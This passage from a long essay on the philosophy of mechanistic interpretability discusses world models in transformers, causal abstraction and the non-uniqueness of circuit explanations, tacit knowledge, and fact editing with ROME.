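Vafa and colleagues drew a map from the journeys of the network trained on random walks, and it included streets with impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. Correct journeys with random errors added at the same rate gave a much more accurate map, so occasional errors did not seem to explain the result. The researchers also tested detours. When they replaced 10% of the turns chosen by the network trained on shortest routes with random legal turns, its share of valid journeys fell from 99% to 8%. The random-walk network was far more robust, but its share still fell to 51% when they replaced 75% of its turns with the legal turns it rated least likely.

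This looked like strong evidence that a network can navigate without a coherent map. In September 2026, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas reported in *World Modeling in Transformers* that they had found an accurate map inside the random-walk network. For 99.6% of intersections, they could detect the taxi's presence from the activations with at least 90% accuracy. To test the connections between intersections, they added the activation direction for one intersection, gave the network a turn as input and measured which intersection's direction grew most. The correct next intersection's direction grew most for 77% of streets and was among the top five for 93%.

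The network also had what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a circular arrangement of activations that encodes the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations. The network's map is separate from the mechanism that uses it to navigate, and either can fail while the other still works.

They traced the strange journeys to superposition. The network packs directions for 4,516 intersections into a small part of its activation space, where 244 dimensions hold 90% of their variation. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions, so mistaking one for another is often harmless. On long journeys far from the destination, which were rare in training, the signal for the current position weakens and noise can activate the wrong intersection. Removing this noise reduced the probability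 of illegal turns by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure.

The compression test measured something other than what its designers intended. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that met at the same intersection, including 94 that failed the test. In every pair, the network represented the correct intersection for both routes. The failures occurred later, when the test continued the routes into unfamiliar conditions.

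Beckmann and colleagues conclude that the network meets both philosophical conditions, structural correspondence and exploitation. The evidence for correspondence is good, because one intersection's state leads to another's in a way that mirrors the streets. For exploitation, they cite a test in which they moved the taxi's encoded position next to its destination and the network made the correct turn. This worked for 99.3% of the intersections they could test, but the standard was generous, since one successful situation per intersection was enough. The test mainly shows that the network uses the taxi's current position. The way one intersection's state leads to the next is better evidence that the network uses the relations between positions, as Shea's condition requires.

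Their main analysis concerns the network that had done best on Vafa's tests, so it does not show that the networks trained on shortest routes have accurate internal maps. It does show that a map reconstructed from a network's behaviour may differ greatly from the map inside it.

### Planets and chess

A world model should also help with new tasks. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on simulated orbits until it could predict the positions of planets in solar systems outside its training data. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Its predictions implied a law of gravity that differed from Newton's and changed with the set of data. Networks trained on Othello had a related weakness. When they learned new tasks from a few examples, they tended to treat boards with the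 same legal next moves as the same board.

The planetary result shows that the network did not readily apply Newton's model, but it could still have had a different one. As Vafa and colleagues describe, Kepler predicted orbits from their shapes without a theory of force. The grouping of Othello boards resembles what Beckmann and colleagues later found in the taxi network, where intersections with the same legal turns had similar directions in an otherwise accurate map.

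In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (February 2026), Balogh and Jelasity searched more aggressively for failures. They trained 24 chess networks and called a network sound if it never answered a legal sequence of moves with an illegal one. To test this, an opponent program looked for the legal move most likely to lead to an illegal reply. None of the networks was sound. The standard network trained on ten million random games made legal predictions at least 99.75% of the time on ordinary test games, yet the opponent forced it into an illegal move in 97% of games.

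Balogh and Jelasity also report that the board positions their probes decoded had no causal role in most of the networks. When an opponent chose moves to confuse the probe, most of the network's illegal replies were also illegal on the decoded board, so the network could have avoided them by using that board. For the standard network trained on ten million random games, only 14% of the illegal replies would have been legal on the decoded board. Balogh and Jelasity also calculated which changes to the activations would most affect the probe and which would most affect the predicted move, and found the two almost perpendicular.

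This evidence is weaker than the interventions on Othello-GPT. Random directions in a space of 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, and the probes read only the last layer, by which point the network may already have used the board to choose its move. In Othello-GPT, the most effective interventions began at the fourth of eight layers. A more direct test would be to change the decoded board in the middle layers of the chess networks and check whether the legal moves change with it.

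## Levels of explanation and the question of which algorithm a network runs

A network can contain an accurate map of Manhattan and still give wrong directions. To explain what it does, researchers also need to know how it turns its representations into output. They often frame this as the question of which algorithm the network runs. Cognitive scientists have long asked the same question about brains, and some philosophers have argued that it has no definite answer.

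### Marr's levels and the idea of a mechanism

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr described three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents its inputs and outputs and what steps lead from one to the other. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. Marr's example was a cash register. At the computational level, it adds prices, because the order of the goods shouldn't change the total. Its algorithm might add decimal digits from right to left or work in binary, and either algorithm could be implemented with gears or chips.

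*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies these levels to neural networks. Researchers know almost everything about the implementation, because they can read every weight and repeat every multiplication. They lack an explanation at the algorithmic level, so complete access to a network doesn't amount to understanding it.

In *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), the philosophers of biology Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver argued that biologists explain a phenomenon by describing parts and activities whose organisation regularly produces it. Craver later proposed a test for whether a part belongs to a mechanism. Changing the part should change the whole's behaviour, and inducing that behaviour should change the part's activity. Interpretability researchers run similar tests when they ablate a direction and see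 what happens to the output, or give a network text about cats and see which directions become active. Craver's levels relate a whole to its parts, unlike Marr's, which are three descriptions of the same system.

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) propose studying a trained network as biologists study an organism, by dividing it into functional parts, locating these and manipulating them. Most existing methods for explaining AI decisions, they argue, address a particular question, such as which parts of a picture influenced its classification. Their example is CLIP, an image model that classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Highlighting the label would not explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who examined CLIP's neurons found some that respond to both images and text, which explains the mistake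 and helps predict others like it.

### Single units or patterns across a population

Neuroscientists disagree about what the parts of such an explanation should be. In 2021 David Barack and John Krakauer contrasted a "Sherringtonian" view, which explains thinking through specialised cells and their connections, with a "Hopfieldian" view, which explains it through patterns of activity across populations of cells. Andy Zou and colleagues applied this contrast to AI in *Representation Engineering* (2023), associating research on neurons and circuits with the first view and their own approach with the second. They gave a model prompts that differed in one respect, found the main direction in which its activations differed, and used that direction to monitor or steer the model.

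Circuit-level and population-level approaches differ less sharply than their names suggest, since researchers who study circuits also came to treat directions across many neurons as the vehicles of representation. The approaches differ more in what they leave unexplained. If changing a population pattern for the sum of two numbers changes a model's answer, researchers know that the sum matters, but not how the model computed it or what the model does with it next.

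### A test for algorithms

*Causal abstraction* is a formal account of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated system. The algorithm may ignore many details, but changing one of its variables must have the same effect as making the corresponding change in the system. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turned this requirement into an experiment called the interchange intervention.

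Suppose a network correctly adds three numbers, a + b + c. The hypothesis is that it first stores S = a + b at some location L and then adds c. The researcher runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and saves the activations at L, which should encode S = 9. The researcher then runs it on (1, 2, 3), replaces the activations at L with the saved ones and lets the network finish. Without the replacement the output would be 6. If the hypothesis is right, it should now be 9 + 3 = 12. Other outputs would point to other explanations:

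| Output | What the saved activations seem to have supplied |
|---|---|
| 12 | a + b |
| 6 | Nothing that affects the sum |
| 15 | All three numbers, or the final total |
| 9 | Only a, or only b |

A different source, such as (4, 7, 6), would distinguish the two possibilities in the last row. Copying only a would give 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and copying only b would give 1 + 7 + 3 = 11.

One success could be luck, and the hypothesis requires an output of a′ + b′ + c for every input (a, b, c) and every source (a′, b′, c′). With numbers from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million pairs of input and source. A failure rules out only location L. To reject the algorithm altogether, the researcher would have to try every other location and every way S could be encoded there.

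Success shows more than a probe could, because it establishes that L carries the information about a and b that the later layers need and that they use it. The test as described doesn't prove Geiger and colleagues' further conclusion that the network has combined a and b into their sum at L. If L held a and b separately and the network added them later, copying both would also produce 12. To check whether L holds them separately, the researcher could look for a part of L that, when exchanged, changes only a.

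Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that judge whether one sentence, such as "every baker eats no bread", follows from another. Their algorithm compares matching phrases in the two sentences and combines the results. A network based on BERT got 88% of new examples right, and an older type of network got 46%. For each phrase, the researchers took 1,000 examples that the network had answered correctly and tried all million pairs. They then looked for the largest set of examples within which every exchange had the predicted effect. They found a substantial set for almost every phrase in the BERT-based network, and much smaller sets in the older one. Probes detected information about the relation between the phrases at nearly every location, but exchanges had the predicted effect at only a few.

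Those experiments exchanged the whole list of activations at a location. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, allowed for variables that share neurons. They trained a rotation of the activation space, exchanged some of the rotated coordinates and rotated back. On a task of judging whether two pairs of objects are both matched or both mismatched, they found the expected algorithm only after rotating. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, later described many other methods in the same terms, including patching, steering and sparse autoencoders. But researchers who transform activations before testing them need to decide which transformations to allow.

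### Rocks, walls and unrestricted mappings

Philosophers of mind faced this problem when they asked what makes a brain, or anything else, run a program. A simple answer is that its physical states correspond to the program's states and occur in the same order. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that on this answer every ordinary object runs every program of a basic kind. Suppose a program passes through states A, B, A, B. A rock's temperature and internal vibrations change constantly, so over four seconds it passes through four different states. If we call the first and third "A" and the second and fourth "B", the rock has run the program. John Searle made a similar claim in 1992, which *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) quotes. He argued that for any program and any complex enough object, there is a way to describe the object so that it counts as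 running the program. His example was the wall behind him, which would count as running a word processor.

Chalmers replied that the mapping must also hold counterfactually. A program specifies what would happen from states it never enters and on inputs it never receives, but our labels for the rock cover only the states it passed through in those four seconds. He also required each part of the program's state to correspond to a separate part of the object, with matching causal relations between the parts. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) calls the counterfactual requirement the natural reply to the rock example.

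*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) makes Chalmers's idea precise. On its definition, a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system after some permitted transformation of the system's variables. Interchange interventions test the counterfactuals directly by putting a network into states it would not have reached by itself.

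This seems to solve the problem for rocks, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that the problem remains for neural networks. If any reversible mapping is allowed, a network that solves a task matches every algorithm for that task. A network that adds the numbers a, b and c would match "add a and b first" and "add b and c first" equally well. The theorem assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that no two of them produce the same activations at any layer, and that each possible output can be reached from some activations at every layer. The network must also be large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

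Under these assumptions, the mapping can carry out the algorithm itself. No two inputs share activations, so a sufficiently complicated mapping can identify the input from its activations. It can then pick activations that make the remaining layers give the algorithm's answer, since some activations lead to each output. Geiger, Harding and Icard call this an even stronger triviality argument than the old ones, because the mapping meets the causal and counterfactual demands that were supposed to rule out the rock as a computer.

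Sutter and colleagues also trained such mappings. On the task with two pairs of objects, they used a network with three layers of 16 units. Rotations worked less well at the third layer, which would normally suggest that the variables are hard to find there. Mappings made from a small reversible neural network were almost perfect at every layer. They even reached over 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

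They then tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two largest of their four models learned the task. Yet when the weights were random, the complex mappings matched the algorithm in 100% of exchanges on models of all four sizes. The theorem does not cover these results, because it applies only to networks that solve the task.

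A mapping that exists may still be impossible to find in practice. No mapping did better than about 50% for an algorithm that copied the first object. In the sentence task, a mapping trained on one set of names failed on new names, which suggests that it had partly memorised its training data.

### How many explanations fit one network

Rival explanations can also arise without exotic mappings. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search completely. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits, or subsets of the network's units and connections, that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. They could interpret each circuit as a sequence of logical steps in an average of 535.8 ways. They also tested two candidate algorithms and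 found 159 mappings onto the network that passed every interchange intervention, with at least one for each algorithm.

Some of the interpretations come from the choice of threshold above which a neuron's activation counts as "true". Suppose the activation is 0 when neither input is true, 1 when one is and 2 when both are. The neuron then computes OR if the threshold is 0.5 and AND if it is 1.5. These interpretations hardly conflict, because the neuron counts the true inputs and both follow from that count. They would become one interpretation if we described the neuron with numbers as well as logical steps, so the totals probably overstate the disagreement. The result for the two algorithms is harder to dismiss, because their intermediate steps differ.

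As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when Méloux and colleagues started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the numbers, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but only up to four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

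Nobody can search a language model this thoroughly, but Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested every subset of small groups of neurons. The model had to answer questions in two steps. One question, for example, leads through Simba, the hero of *The Lion King*, to the villain Scar. Copying 12 neurons' activations from a question about the hero usually made the model prefer "Simba". Among the cases where the full group had this effect, two subsets with no neurons in common could each produce it in 3 of 10 for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for a third. Different neurons may simply be doing the same job in one algorithm. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) describes an earlier study in which different circuits carried out the same computation, but reports that its own circuits, which varied with reasonable choices of method, were not interchangeable.

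### Does it help to allow only simple mappings?

Researchers can avoid the theorem's conclusion by allowing only rotations or other linear mappings. The definition of a world model used a similar restriction for the same reason. Linear mappings are more than a convenience, because later layers can easily read a direction. In Sutter and colleagues' largest language model, the success of linear mappings rose roughly in step with the model's ability, whereas the most complex mappings worked before the model had learned anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) adds that a larger and more complex set of candidate explanations makes it more likely that one will fit by chance.

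Allowing only linear mappings also assumes that a network stores its variables along directions, but at least some small networks store things in other ways. A researcher who uses this restriction could wrongly conclude that such a network lacks a variable it does store. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that their results favour linear mappings but say they cannot justify it formally.

Still, an assumption of this kind can make a claim worth testing. Under the theorem's conditions, some mapping always matches the network to the algorithm, but the claim that a rotation does so can be false, and sometimes is. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. The method taught in school computes 27 + 64 by adding 7 and 4, writing 1 and carrying 1. If the model has a variable for the carried digit, replacing its value with the one from 18 + 11,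 where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 91 to 81. No rotation that researchers have trained reliably produces this change.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, got the exchange to work with a mapping only slightly more flexible, which rotates the activations and then applies a linear transformation to just two dimensions. But when they deleted those two dimensions, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. The mapping had apparently joined two directions that the model does not connect, one that separates sums with a carried 1 from sums without and another that shifts the answer by ten. A language model can sometimes compensate for a deleted part, so the test is strong evidence but not proof.

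This resembles the three-unit network in which patching activated a normally silent unit, except that here the steering direction can be one the model uses in other situations. Sutter, Yao and colleagues proved that linear mappings can create such false variables under fairly common conditions, and that rotations can do so under stricter ones. They also deliberately built an absurd case in a smaller model, where swapping the gender of a sentence's subject made the verb plural, as if the model followed a rule that men take "is" and women take "are".

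Simplicity is therefore a meaningful assumption, but it does not guarantee that a mapping is correct. It works best as one hypothesis among several, checked against evidence that the mapping was not trained to fit. In the sentence task, testing on new names exposed the overfitted mapping. Testing on new sums would not have exposed the false carry variable, because it also worked on sums outside its training data. Deleting the variable showed that it was false.

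### One explanation or many

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem's consequence and are willing to say that a network implements every algorithm that some mapping connects it to, since the mapping gives researchers control over the network, at least in principle. But they deny that every such algorithm explains what the network does. A good explanation should predict behaviour in new situations, and which situations matter depends on what people want to know. If a child can tell whether two pairs of shapes or faces match in the same way, the explanation that the child compares two relations predicts that the child will also succeed with pairs of arrows. An algorithm that reaches the right answers only through a contorted mapping doesn't support such predictions.

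Méloux and colleagues discuss a more relaxed view, that several explanations are acceptable if each helps people predict or control the network. Physicists, for example, use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which make the same predictions but describe the world differently. Williams and colleagues' pluralism about features, which they used to defuse the problem of feature splitting, is similar. Pluralism fits Marr's levels well, because an account of what a network computes does not compete with an account of how it computes it.

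But Méloux and colleagues deliberately kept the behaviour and the level of description fixed, so their explanations are rival accounts of the same thing. Pluralism about them is convincing only as long as they lead to the same predictions about everything anyone wants to predict. Two algorithms for addition may give the same sums but imply different mistakes when part of the network is damaged, or different effects of further training. If so, a researcher who cares about those cases has a reason to choose between the algorithms, and an experiment could settle which one the network runs.

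Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the search for a single explanation. They argue that a network that performs well on new data has learned some regularity, and that its internal steps are already an explanation of its behaviour, which researchers can extract. An explanation is *explanatorily faithful* if its intermediate states closely match the network's activations layer by layer, and not just its outputs. But they think the best description depends on the concepts people already have and how much precision they need. A safety guarantee requires more precision than rough steering.

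Deciding whether an algorithm's states "closely match" lists of activations requires a way of mapping one to the other, and that mapping was the source of the problem. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view that explanations compress what they explain suggests an answer. If the length of the mapping counts as part of the explanation, a mapping that has to store an answer for every input compresses nothing, which makes the algorithm attached to it a less appealing explanation. This would exclude the worst cases without requiring every variable to lie along a direction. It would not determine how much extra complexity a slightly better match is worth, a trade-off that Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to make.

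Ayonrinde and Jaburi also acknowledge that the field depends on a conjecture, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise. The XOR networks show that even if this is true, it is not enough to identify which algorithm a network runs. Both of the algorithms that Méloux and colleagues tested are easy to understand, but they still could not determine from interchange interventions which one the network used.

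## Tacit knowledge and the editing of facts inside a model

Linguists and philosophers disagreed about which grammar a speaker follows long before anyone asked which algorithm a neural network runs. English speakers notice that "the child seems sleeping" is wrong, though few could say what rule it breaks. In 1965 Noam Chomsky explained such judgements by proposing that speakers tacitly know a grammar, which linguists then try to write down. W. V. Quine objected in 1970 that different sets of rules can pick out the same sentences as grammatical. A speaker's behaviour fits all of these sets, and if the speaker can't state any of them, it is unclear what would make one of them the grammar the speaker tacitly knows.

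Quine's question also applies to the claim that a language model knows that Paris is in France. The model may have one state that explains all its answers about where Paris is, or it may have memorised many separate sentences. (AI safety researchers have a further worry about "latent knowledge", which a model has but does not report.)

Michael Polanyi used "tacit" differently, to describe skills such as recognising a face or riding a bicycle, which people cannot fully put into words. He wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". A linguist can state Chomsky's rules, even though the speaker never could. The philosophers who took up Quine's challenge were concerned with rules like Chomsky's.

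### Evans's language of a hundred sentences

In 1981 Gareth Evans answered Quine with an invented language of ten names and ten predicates. A sentence combines one name with one predicate, so there are 100 sentences. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, describes two theories of what the sentences mean. The first has a separate axiom for each sentence, for example that "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald. The second has 21 axioms. Ten give the person each name refers to, ten give the property each predicate stands for, and the last makes a sentence true if the person named has the property.

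The theories agree about every sentence, so nobody could choose between them by testing what a fluent speaker understands. Evans therefore treated them as claims about what causes that understanding. On the first theory, 100 separate states underlie it. On the second there are 20, one for each name and predicate, and each state contributes to understanding ten sentences. If the second theory is right, someone who has met "a" and "F" only in other sentences should understand "Fa" on first hearing it. Someone who loses the state for "a" through a brain injury should stop understanding ten sentences, and losing the state for "F" as well should bring the total to 19. On the first theory, a speaker could stop understanding any one sentence and still understand the other 99.

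Wright noticed that Evans had 20 states for 21 axioms. The state for each name already disposes the speaker to combine it correctly with any predicate, so the last axiom adds nothing to the explanation, although the theory is useless without it. Wright also thought a critic could accept all the evidence about learning and loss and still keep the 100 axioms, adding only that some of them share a physical cause. He preferred to start from the information a system would need. To explain how pigeons find their way home, for instance, one could design a program that does it and then ask how a pigeon embodies that program. He saw no reason to expect one physical state for each axiom.

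Evans did not regard tacit knowledge as a kind of belief. A rat's "belief" that a food is poisonous is only a disposition to avoid that food after it once made the rat ill. A person with the same belief might avoid the food, keep it from the children, serve it to an enemy or take tiny doses to build up resistance, depending on many other beliefs and desires. Tacit knowledge of the axiom for "a" resembles the rat's state, because it serves only to produce judgements about sentences containing "a".

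### Davies's conditions for networks

Martin Davies turned this idea into a test for neural networks in 1990. Budding's *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) illustrates the test with a network that completes prompts about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". Davies's first condition, semantic description, is that the inputs and outputs have meanings, as they do here. His main condition, causal systematicity, is that when several inputs and outputs follow a common pattern, as all the prompts about the Eiffel Tower do, a single mechanism in the network must explain them all. A network that had memorised the answer to each prompt separately would give the same answers but fail this condition. The condition of syntactic structure requires the inputs in each group to share a property that triggers the common mechanism.

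Davies concluded that networks with distributed representations do not meet the condition of syntactic structure. He relied on Smolensky's observation that such a network may represent coffee by one pattern of activity in "a cup of coffee" and by a slightly different one in "drinking coffee". If no pattern is common to both, the two representations may not engage the same mechanism.

Budding replies that the condition does not require an identical property. Words with similar meanings have similar vectors, and she proposes that this similarity is enough, because it lets the network recognise inputs with similar meanings and process them in the same way.

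Closeness matters less than she suggests. Blackpool Tower was modelled on the Eiffel Tower and people write similar things about both, yet the network has to give different answers about where they are. A network that memorised each prompt separately could also start from the same word vectors as one with a common mechanism. The weakened condition therefore can't be used to distinguish the two kinds of network, and the distinction has to rest entirely on causal systematicity. At most, closeness helps to explain how a network could become causally systematic.

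Budding also concedes too much to Davies in one respect. A GPT model starts with the same vector for a word wherever the word occurs, apart from a component for its position in the text. Two prompts that both contain "Eiffel Tower" therefore share an exact property at the input, as Davies required. Budding's weaker condition matters only when prompts refer to the same thing in different words.

### Finding a fact and changing it

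Budding's evidence for causal systematicity comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). Meng and colleagues tried to find where a model stores a fact and then change it there. They treated a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Space Needle", "is located in" and "Seattle".

Their method for finding facts, *causal tracing*, is a form of patching. The model first completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" normally. The researchers then add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", so that the model usually gets the answer wrong, and repeat the noisy run with one activation patched in from the normal run. The effect of that activation is

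P("Seattle" with noise and the activation restored) − P("Seattle" with noise).

In tests of 1,000 facts on GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last piece of the subject's name, recovered an average of 8.7 points. Most of this recovery came from the layer's *MLP*, the component that processes each position in the text separately. Little came from attention, which brings in information from other positions. Meng and colleagues inferred that MLPs in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and output facts about it.

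To test this, they developed an editing method called ROME. It treats one of the MLP's weight matrices, W, as a memory in which a key **k** retrieves a value **v** = W**k**. The key is the pattern of activations at the end of the subject's name, averaged over a number of short random lead-ins. The researchers search for a new value **v*** that makes the model give the answer they want, and then write it into the matrix:

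Ŵ = W + (**v*** − W**k***)(C⁻¹**k***)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹**k***)ᵀ**k***)

Here C measures how the entries of typical keys vary together. This is the change that gives **k*** its new value while disturbing the other stored values least.

For example, suppose a memory's keys have two entries, its values are single numbers, and C is the identity matrix, so it can be ignored. If W = (3, 1), the Space Needle's key is (1, 1) and the Eiffel Tower's is (1, −1), then multiplying W by each key gives the values 4 and 2. To raise the Space Needle's value to 10, the method adds 3 to both weights, which gives (6, 4). The Space Needle now has the value 6 + 4 = 10, and the Eiffel Tower still has 6 − 4 = 2. A key close to the Space Needle's, such as (1, 0.8), rises from 3.8 to 9.2. An edit can therefore affect slightly different prompts about the same subject, but it can also change the values of other subjects with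 similar keys.

Meng and colleagues tested edits that inserted false facts. They counted how often the model assigned the new answer a higher probability than the old one, on the original prompt and on paraphrases. They also checked that the old answer remained more likely for similar subjects for which it was still correct.

| Method, on GPT-2 XL | New answer on the prompt (%) | New answer on paraphrases (%) | Old answer kept for similar subjects (%) |
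|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Ordinary training of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| The same, with limited weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

After researchers changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine in the model, it wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. What it wrote about another physicist, Robert Millikan, did not change in the same way.

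Budding takes such results as preliminary evidence that the edited MLP works as one of Davies's common mechanisms, since changing it affects most prompts about a fact and few others. She notes that a perfectly systematic network would score 100% on both paraphrases and similar subjects. That standard is too strict for similar subjects, because the unedited model scored only 78.1% on them and ROME lowered that score by less than three points.

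The paraphrase result helps Budding less. The paraphrases in this test always keep the exact wording of the subject's name, and ROME builds its key from that name. The high score shows that prompts containing the same name go through a common process, as one would expect if they shared a property in Davies's strict sense. Budding's weaker condition needs evidence from different words for the same thing, and *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) supplies some. It describes an edit after which the model should recommend a lawyer for a toothache. If the edit had changed a fact, the model should also recommend a lawyer when the prompt uses a synonym for "toothache". In tests of this kind on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B, ROME scored much lower than it did on the edited sentences themselves.

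### Edits that work where the fact is not

If an edit succeeds because it reaches the place where the model stores a fact, it should work best where causal tracing finds that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. Tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT usually edit, but editing within that range still worked. At layer 6, ROME's standard choice for GPT-J, edits were very slightly less successful for facts that tracing located there, with a correlation of −0.13. Across all the layers tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

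The correlation alone is weak evidence because edits at layer 6 achieved 99% of the possible improvement on average, leaving little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues found similar results with other measures of success, other editing methods and another set of facts. They also tried erasing and strengthening facts, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. The high success rate is also a problem for the idea that knowledge is located in particular layers, because edits scored above 96% at every layer they tried except the last.

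Hase and colleagues suggest that a model accumulates information about a subject over many layers, and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. This partly agrees with Meng and colleagues' earlier conjecture that any of the middle layers could store any fact. If an edit can store a fact in any of several layers, its success in one layer is little evidence of where the model had stored the fact.

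The same difficulty affects Budding's argument. She acknowledges that tracing may not find the right place and that a common mechanism may extend over several layers. But a successful edit might install a new common mechanism. If a model had memorised 50 sentences about the Eiffel Tower separately, and they all passed through the same early layer, an edit there could still change all 50 answers. Evans's test of loss would be more informative, because if damage to one mechanism removed the answers to all the prompts about the Eiffel Tower's location and to no others, the mechanism must have been there already.

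### Facts that do not connect with other facts

A person who learns that the capital of Canada has moved to Rome will also conclude that Rome is the capital of Canada. Edits with ROME don't reliably have this effect. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* tested reversed sentences like these and found that ROME did much worse on them than on the sentences it had edited, as it had with synonyms. The paper concludes that the edits changed word patterns too brittle to count as factual knowledge.

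That conclusion depends on what one compares the edits with. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues showed that ordinary training has a similar limitation, which they called the reversal curse. Models that had learned "A is B" often couldn't name A when asked about B. An edited model's failure in the reverse direction therefore doesn't show that the inserted fact differs from facts learned in training. It may show that both are less like human knowledge than calling them "knowledge" suggests.

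Editing a fact inside a model also often fails to change answers that depend on it. If a model is edited to say that someone has a new brother, its answers about that person's parents' children should change too. Roi Cohen and colleagues tested thousands of these "ripple effects" in 2023 and found that editing methods did not change the related answers consistently. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

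### Networks that learned 16 and 17 propositions

Long before anyone edited a language model, the philosophers William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued that a network might have no separate states to edit. In 1989 they trained a small network to classify 16 propositions, such as "Dogs have fur", as true or false, and a second network to classify the same 16 plus "Fish have eggs".

Everyday psychology, they said, treats beliefs as separate items. A person can acquire or lose one belief at a time, and can act on one belief when another would also have been reason enough. Someone who wants both to see a colleague and to collect the post, for example, might go to the office only because of the colleague. In their first network, however, every weight helped to store all 16 propositions. Its weights also differed throughout from those of the second network, and the two networks shared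 nothing identifiable as the belief that dogs have fur. They concluded that if human memory works like this, people have no beliefs of the everyday sort.

The arithmetic of ROME shows a gap in this argument. In the two-weight example, the edit changed both weights but left the Eiffel Tower's value unchanged. Facts that share all their weights can still be separate, in the sense that one can be changed without affecting the others. The small networks also had few weights for their propositions to share, whereas a language model has billions.

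Their point about acting on one belief and not another is harder to answer by looking at weights. Chalmers distinguishes *dispositional* attitudes, which a person has even while asleep, from *occurrent* ones, which are active at a given time. He suggests that a neural network's weights encode dispositional attitudes and its activations encode occurrent ones. Two facts that share weights could then produce different activations, so a researcher could tell which fact was affecting the output. This would also help explain why causal tracing doesn't predict editing success, because tracing examines activations during one prompt, while ROME changes weights that the model uses for every prompt.

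Ramsey, Stich and Garon could reply that real edits don't separate facts as cleanly as the arithmetic suggests, because keys in a language model overlap. A model's facts would then be separate only to a degree. This is easier to reconcile with an account of tacit knowledge than with everyday psychology, because Wright had already allowed that the pieces of information in a theory need not match physical states one to one.

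### Can a model know something false?

Researchers usually call this work "knowledge editing", but philosophers disagree about what knowledge is. *Defining Knowledge* (2024), by Fierro and colleagues, compares definitions from epistemology and examines what each would require of a language model. A simple definition equates knowledge with true belief, and a more familiar one also requires justification. In 1963 Edmund Gettier argued that justified true belief is still not enough for knowledge, because a justified belief can be true by luck.

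Whether an edit can give a model knowledge depends on how knowledge is defined. Suppose researchers insert a random birthplace for an obscure poet and it happens to be correct. The model might then know the birthplace according to the first definition, but it would have no justification. The question does not arise in most experiments, because researchers deliberately insert falsehoods to distinguish the edit from what the model learned earlier. If knowledge has to be true, no edit can make a model know that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. These experiments can still test whether the model treats the falsehood as it treats the things it has learned to be true.

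### How deeply a model holds an inserted fact

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) assess "belief depth" by testing whether a model uses the inserted fact in distantly related tasks, whether it keeps to the fact when challenged, and whether its internal representation of the fact resembles those of true statements. Using the fact in many tasks is close to what Evans thought separated a person's beliefs from the rat's aversion.

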